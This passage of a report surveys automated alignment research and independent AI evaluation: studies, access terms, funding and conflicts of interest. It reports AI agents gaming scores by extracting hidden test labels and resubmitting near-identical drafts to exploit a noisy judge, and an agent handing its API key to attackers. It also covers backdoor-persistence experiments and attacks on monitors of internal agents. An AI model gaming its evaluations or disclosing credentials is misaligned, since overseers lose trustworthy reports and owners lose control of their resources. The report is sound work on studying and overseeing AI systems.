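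*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), an earlier study also from Anthropic, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 including computing.

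One of the agents' ideas worked on mathematics and programming as well as chat data, but another failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top-scoring ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts, such as assuming that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was correct.

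Anthropic later found that Claude could extract the hidden test labels. The April agents submitted predictions and received a score, so an agent could in principle change one prediction at a time and see whether the score rose. The August agents had to submit a trained model instead, which prevented them from using that method.

### Work by independent organisations

Nonprofits and university groups have published little that compares with this. The nearest equivalent comes from a new alignment team at Arcadia Impact, eight people in London who work closely with the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*). The team's post *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred results, each scored on a shared leaderboard.

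One task was to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, so firmly that later training would not remove it. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then built their own harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. A second run with one fewer agent went similarly. The team considers this by far its most successful task, and suspects that the agents did better research because they could no longer raise their score.

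In the least successful task, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread among AI safety researchers, and a judge model scored their drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied at random and kept resubmitting the same text for a higher score. One agent returned to research after a restart, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

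A good score could hide this kind of behaviour. On a third task, the researcher in charge thought that every agent had done valuable work. The team then copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked the copies what they were trying to achieve. One agent had submitted more than ten near-identical versions to exploit noise in the score. The team acknowledges that the copies' answers could be false, so the submissions are stronger evidence.

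A smaller project came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes leaving Claude to work overnight on a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for studying models rather than aligning them. By morning the score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and it reached 0.97 within another day with occasional human input. Part of the gain came from an algorithm that Claude found in a 2010 paper.

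Computing costs are only part of the reason there is so little independent work. Training all 1,601 methods in the August study for 30 minutes each would take about 800 hours on one chip, which some university groups could afford. People's time is harder to find. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses for every benchmark they considered, built the isolated evaluator and the monitors, and recruited 28 specialists. Resolution, a new nonprofit that plans to automate alignment research on a large scale, argues that the engineering is difficult for small organisations. Anthropic has released its code and benchmarks, which removes some of that work, but outsiders still cannot test their methods on an unreleased model like the early Opus 4.8.

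### The case against relying on scores

Three months before the August study, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that success of this kind might not extend to the hardest parts of alignment. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. The plan has to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

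Their first premise is that some of the necessary work has no reliable score.

| Kind of task | Example | How well people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Proving a theorem | There is a clear test, and experts agree |
| Fuzzy but easy to supervise | Deciding whether a picture shows a bus | People judge well without a precise rule |
| Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Deciding what an honesty test implies about a more advanced model | People's judgement is systematically flawed |

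Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as audits and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far that evidence applies to the dangerous model itself.

The next premise concerns how evidence from separate papers combines. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If half of each paper's risk comes from a single shared assumption, the chance is about 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this problem worse, because copies of one model have the same weights and training. An overall assessment could therefore be far too confident even if every paper reported its own uncertainty correctly.

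They also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. For example, if an agent makes 100 errors that reviewers notice and 10 that they miss, and training removes 95 of the noticeable ones, reviewers will miss 10 of the remaining 15. The work is much better, but reviewers may trust it more than they should. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, or produce more research than reviewers can read carefully.

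In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment research the first sign of an error could be the release of a misaligned model. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise work reliably the first time, and they see two possible ways to train them. The first is to train agents on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, as in Transluce's plan to train a model on the results of experiments. But a model that predicts the results of honesty tests is useful only if the tests measure honesty. The second is to divide a judgement into smaller parts that people can check, but combining those parts is still a problem because their errors are correlated.

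### How far the August results answer it

The August results are consistent with this argument, because every failure in the study already had several benchmarks. The researchers chose such failures partly for that reason, and cite the May paper on the danger of automating work that is harder to check. No agent had to decide whether a model was safe to release. But the study shows that agents can do more than raise a single score, since their methods also worked on hidden benchmarks and in audits.

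The best argument for optimism is that more of alignment could become measurable. Wen and colleagues argue that agents can now do the research once a good score exists, so people should focus on designing evaluations. They add that a general solution to training strong models with weak supervision would also help with problems that have no score. On this view, handing the measurable work to agents frees people for the rest. Carlsmith adds in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people can judge research by the process that produced it as well as by the output. The August harness did some of this by freezing each paper before training and checking it against the code.

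Designing an evaluation is often itself hard to supervise. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study by Meta and three universities, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for other research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent designed alone, so that benchmark was too easy to be useful. The agent also built benchmarks with human guidance, on whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms. Claude Opus 5 scored 83 on the version for which a person had described the aim in a sentence, and 66 on the version for which a person had supplied detailed instructions and sources. The comparison is rough because the unaided result comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose itself.

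In Arcadia Impact's backdoor task, by contrast, agents improved a weak test without help, but people had already specified what the backdoor should survive. Agents may be able to improve a measure of a clearly defined goal before they can choose the right thing to measure. Better benchmarks would also not solve the problem of correlated evidence. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code and judged the audits, so a shared blind spot could have affected all three.

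Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the May paper, have since helped to found Resolution, so they evidently do not see their argument as a reason to give up on automation. Resolution plans to combine experiments with mathematical theory, because proofs can expose false progress that experiments would not reveal. However, a proof about a simplified model may not apply to a real one, and choosing the right definitions takes judgement. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time.

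Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could test their premises. In one, an agent would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and reviewers with AI assistance would try to find them. In another, agents would continue real projects whose results appeared after the agents' training, so that researchers could compare the agents' conclusions with the known results. Researchers could also give reviewers the mistakes that people and agents made on those projects, which would help show whether agents' mistakes are harder to catch. The May paper argues that they are but does not measure this.

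## Access, computing power and money

Unlike Anthropic, an independent organisation can study only models that others have released or agreed to share. How it gets access determines which experiments it can run, what it can publish and who can stop the work.

### Open weights and shared hardware

Open-weight models give researchers the most freedom. They can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model and publish without anyone's permission. But the best closed models are more capable, and some failures may appear only in those. Researchers also learn little from downloaded weights about how a company trains its models or monitors them in use.

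Large models also need expensive hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. The eight H100 chips in a typical server have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A group that could run all of Li and colleagues' elicitation experiments on one machine would need a second machine, or a compressed copy of the model, just to load Llama 3.1 405B.

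The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets academics share the hardware. Northeastern University leads the project with about $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large open-weight models running on a central cluster. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a free software library that sends it to the cluster. The cluster runs the model, reads or changes the chosen activations and returns the results. Several researchers can use the same copy of a model, so each group does not have to load its own.

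NDIF can host only models with public weights, so it does not narrow the gap with closed models. Its users also share its capacity, which probably suits a student testing a few hundred prompts better than an agent running thousands of experiments overnight.

### What an API provider can block or see

Outside evaluators of closed models typically have only API access, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. This rules out work on a model's internals, and the provider can refuse other work too. Slocum and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the behaviours behind the Hugging Face attack, could not consistently use the latest models. Two of the Claude models that Hall and Thompson chose as judges refused to label transcripts of misbehaviour. Safeguards against misuse also block some safety tests, because a request to plan a break-in looks much the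 same from a researcher as from a criminal. This skews the published evidence towards models on which the tests can be run, such as GLM 5.2. Companies can make exceptions for organisations they choose, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood in August.

Evaluators who test a model before its release may get better terms than ordinary customers. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one answer describes higher usage quotas for evaluators, though still with explicit caps. One company said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep records of their tests. Another said it would keep none if the evaluator asked, where technically feasible.

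Record-keeping matters because a company that can read an evaluator's test prompts can train its model on them. Suppose a model fails on 10% of an evaluator's 200 prompts. If the company then trains the model on those prompts, a retest may find no failures even though the model still fails on close to 10% of new prompts. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in external evaluation, argues that without this privacy it is hard to fully trust an evaluator's independence or results.

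### Donated credits and the theft at METR

Small organisations can run large experiments on commercial models if the company donates the API credits. These credits are also a target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. At ordinary prices, that is 1.5 times the cost of the AI analysis of the Hugging Face attack.

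A METR researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. AI had written much of the server's software, which contained a flaw that silently switched off the login. The attackers probably found the server by looking through lists of newly registered websites. They asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent gave it to them.

METR took weeks to notice because its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many spurious errors. Its internal dashboard also did not show rate-limited requests to all users. Because of the donation, METR received no bill and could not set a spending limit on the key.

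The stolen key gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their safeguards, which would be much more useful to a criminal. In May, attackers who may have wanted that kind of access used agents to look for weaknesses in METR's systems. METR had accidentally exposed a database that included some sensitive model outputs. An outside security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. An organisation with a handful of staff would find it hard to afford security staff, although it needs them more as it gets deeper access to models.

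### Transluce's six weeks inside OpenAI

Embedded access avoids some of these risks because the most sensitive material stays on the company's machines. It also lets evaluators examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research, another AI evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

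On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made a similar commitment. On 13 November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of a much more limited arrangement. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December and to test how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

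| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Models | A handful, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought |
| Records | Selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents that argue the case for a model's safety |
| Further access | Transluce can ask, and OpenAI decides |
| Payment | None to Transluce or its staff; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
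| Staff | OpenAI reviews and approves each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Public report | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of non-public information |
| Internal-only models | Transluce cannot publish results |
| Full findings | An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

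Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also disclose whether redactions made a meaningful difference. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the report unnoticed.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found early signs of similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell the board committee but could not publish them. The committee may be able to act faster than public pressure would, but outsiders could not check whether it had acted.

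Transluce gives up more control here than in its ordinary work. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* generally allows no more than 60 days between warning a developer and publishing a security vulnerability in a public system. For flaws in behaviour, such as sycophancy, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any warning. The policy makes an exception for binding agreements like this one. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had used a set of principles for assessors to ask for time to fix problems before publication.

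### The other assessors and their critics

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, a role Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

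Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but considers them a retreat from Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

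The missing messages matter because assessors can request only records they know or suspect exist. Reading colleagues' everyday discussions is one way to learn about a problem nobody thought to list. The messages also contain a lot of confidential material unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason to limit access. It could still let assessors search selected channels under supervision.

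*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. A company would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request. The paper also recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Transluce's pilot is a single visit, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access.

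### AEF-1 and the open letter

Two documents from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, provide a standard for judging such terms. The first, AEF-1 (December 2025), sets minimum conditions for any independent evaluation of an AI system. Evaluators must publish policies on conflicts of interest and vulnerability disclosure, and they fill in a checklist about each evaluation.

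The second, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is an open letter dated 18 September. It covers only evaluators who work inside a company, and it sets stricter conditions for companies than the first. More than 200 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Both documents are voluntary. Transluce's pilot meets some of the letter's conditions and falls well short of others.

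| Condition in the letter | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| The evaluator keeps editorial control and takes no payment that depends on its findings | Mostly: Transluce takes no payment, but there are limits on what it can publish |
| The company admits several organisations with different expertise | Yes: OpenAI chose four |
| The evaluator has prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Mostly: the committee gets the full report, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly if other steps fail |
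| The company can redact only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests | No: OpenAI can request the removal of any non-public information |
| The evaluator has protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not among the published terms |
| The evaluator has the same access as highly privileged staff | No: OpenAI selects the models and records |

Transluce helped write the standard it will use to report its conditions. It founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, and its chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the letter. Even so, Transluce was willing to publish terms that fall short of its own demands.

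Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company under test or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and that a co-author of Transluce's mental health evaluation had consulted for OpenAI.

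Neither case shows that anyone changed a result. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the first, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. But readers should not have to rely on evaluators to volunteer such facts, and it would be easy to add a question about the previous four years to the checklist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict where people can work after an assignment.

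AEF-1 also has a loophole for competitors. It bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. The letter largely closes this gap by ruling out evaluators that any frontier company owns or governs, but it does not clearly rule out smaller stakes. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the investment if Anthropic still holds it.

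### A dispute over talking to METR

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give different reasons (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI described a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not because of safety concerns or speaking out.

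Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that he received no further explanation. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

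OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether sharing it broke a reasonable rule. The two accounts could also both be true, because someone can break a confidentiality policy out of concern for safety.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their firing had already discouraged open disagreement. The rules of the new pilots may add to that caution. According to NPR, if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but an employee with a serious concern cannot raise it in confidence. In its letter, the Forum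 asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff and for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but it does not ask for the same protection for employees.

### Who pays for independent work

The evaluator Transluce received 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The donors could not direct the work, but Anthropic employees supplied almost a third of Transluce's income, and the risk of losing it could make Transluce reluctant to publish harsh findings about Anthropic. Because of these donations, Transluce could also be accused of bias when it criticises OpenAI. Its policy requires it to disclose such funding with its results.

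The funding percentages Transluce publishes are less complete than they look. Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave the money. A donation from someone who had left a month earlier and still owned shares in the company would not count as an employee donation. The policy also defines funding as money, so the percentages probably leave out donated computing, which Transluce discloses separately in the research that uses it.

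Transluce does not hold shares in AI developers. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including one held through a spouse or dependent, from evaluating that company's systems. Its policy allows paid evaluations, but Transluce had carried out none by early November 2026.

METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This keeps it from depending on those donors, but it also gives up a large source of money, and METR still needs the companies' models. A group that accepted no help at all from these companies could do little beyond research on open-weight models.

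Budgets are small for work of this kind. In an appeal from around the end of 2025, Transluce sought $11 million for the year. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its research, including new engineers and ten times as much computing power, and 15% ($1.65 million) on evaluating new models and urgent risks. Buying the credits that were donated for the Hugging Face inquiry would have taken about a quarter of that $1.65 million.

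Transluce earned about 20% of its funding from customers and hoped to build that into a sustainable business. Its clients include the EU AI Office. Government contracts would reduce its dependence on AI companies. Raising money from donors takes time away from research. Apollo Research reported in its *18 Month Update* (December 2024) that its leaders spent a lot of time on fundraising and still lacked recurring seven-figure commitments.

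The evaluators also have many ties to one another. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces many of the Forum's members to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. The same people appear at several organisations. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Two members of this network may agree partly because they began with the same assumptions, though shared funders and colleagues do not make their findings wrong. A company that hires several of these evaluators gets less diversity of opinion than their number suggests.

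### What outsiders add and what dependence costs

The best evidence for giving outsiders access is the problems they have found. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. This was a single pilot at a company that had volunteered.

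Independent organisations also publish work that a company might have little reason to release, such as Transluce's comparison of rival companies' models on mental health. A company could run the same test, but readers would have more reason to doubt the result if its own model came first.

Outside researchers usually see a model only when it is nearly finished or after something has gone wrong, which is part of the case against relying on them. They can be given access earlier. For its May 2026 risk report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But each company had to agree, and any of them could refuse next time.

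The possibility of not being invited back can affect a report even if the company never asks for a change. Wijk and colleagues accepted that this had happened at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, but its examples are lawsuits and lost funding, not the loss of the next invitation.

Relying on others for access, computing power or money does less damage when outsiders can repeat the work. If Transluce misjudged a transcript in WeirdChat, another group could download the same model and show the error. Nobody outside OpenAI will be able to rerun the six-week pilot on the same internal records. Criticism of OpenAI in the pilot's report therefore deserves more weight than reassurance, because the pressure to keep access discourages criticism.

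Laws could reduce the pressure by making outside scrutiny compulsory. Inspectors in banking and nuclear power have a legal right to examine the companies they oversee, while AI evaluators mostly depend on being invited. This is starting to change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But because developers choose their own auditors under the Illinois law, an auditor who wants to be rehired will face much the same pressure as an evaluator who hopes to be invited back.
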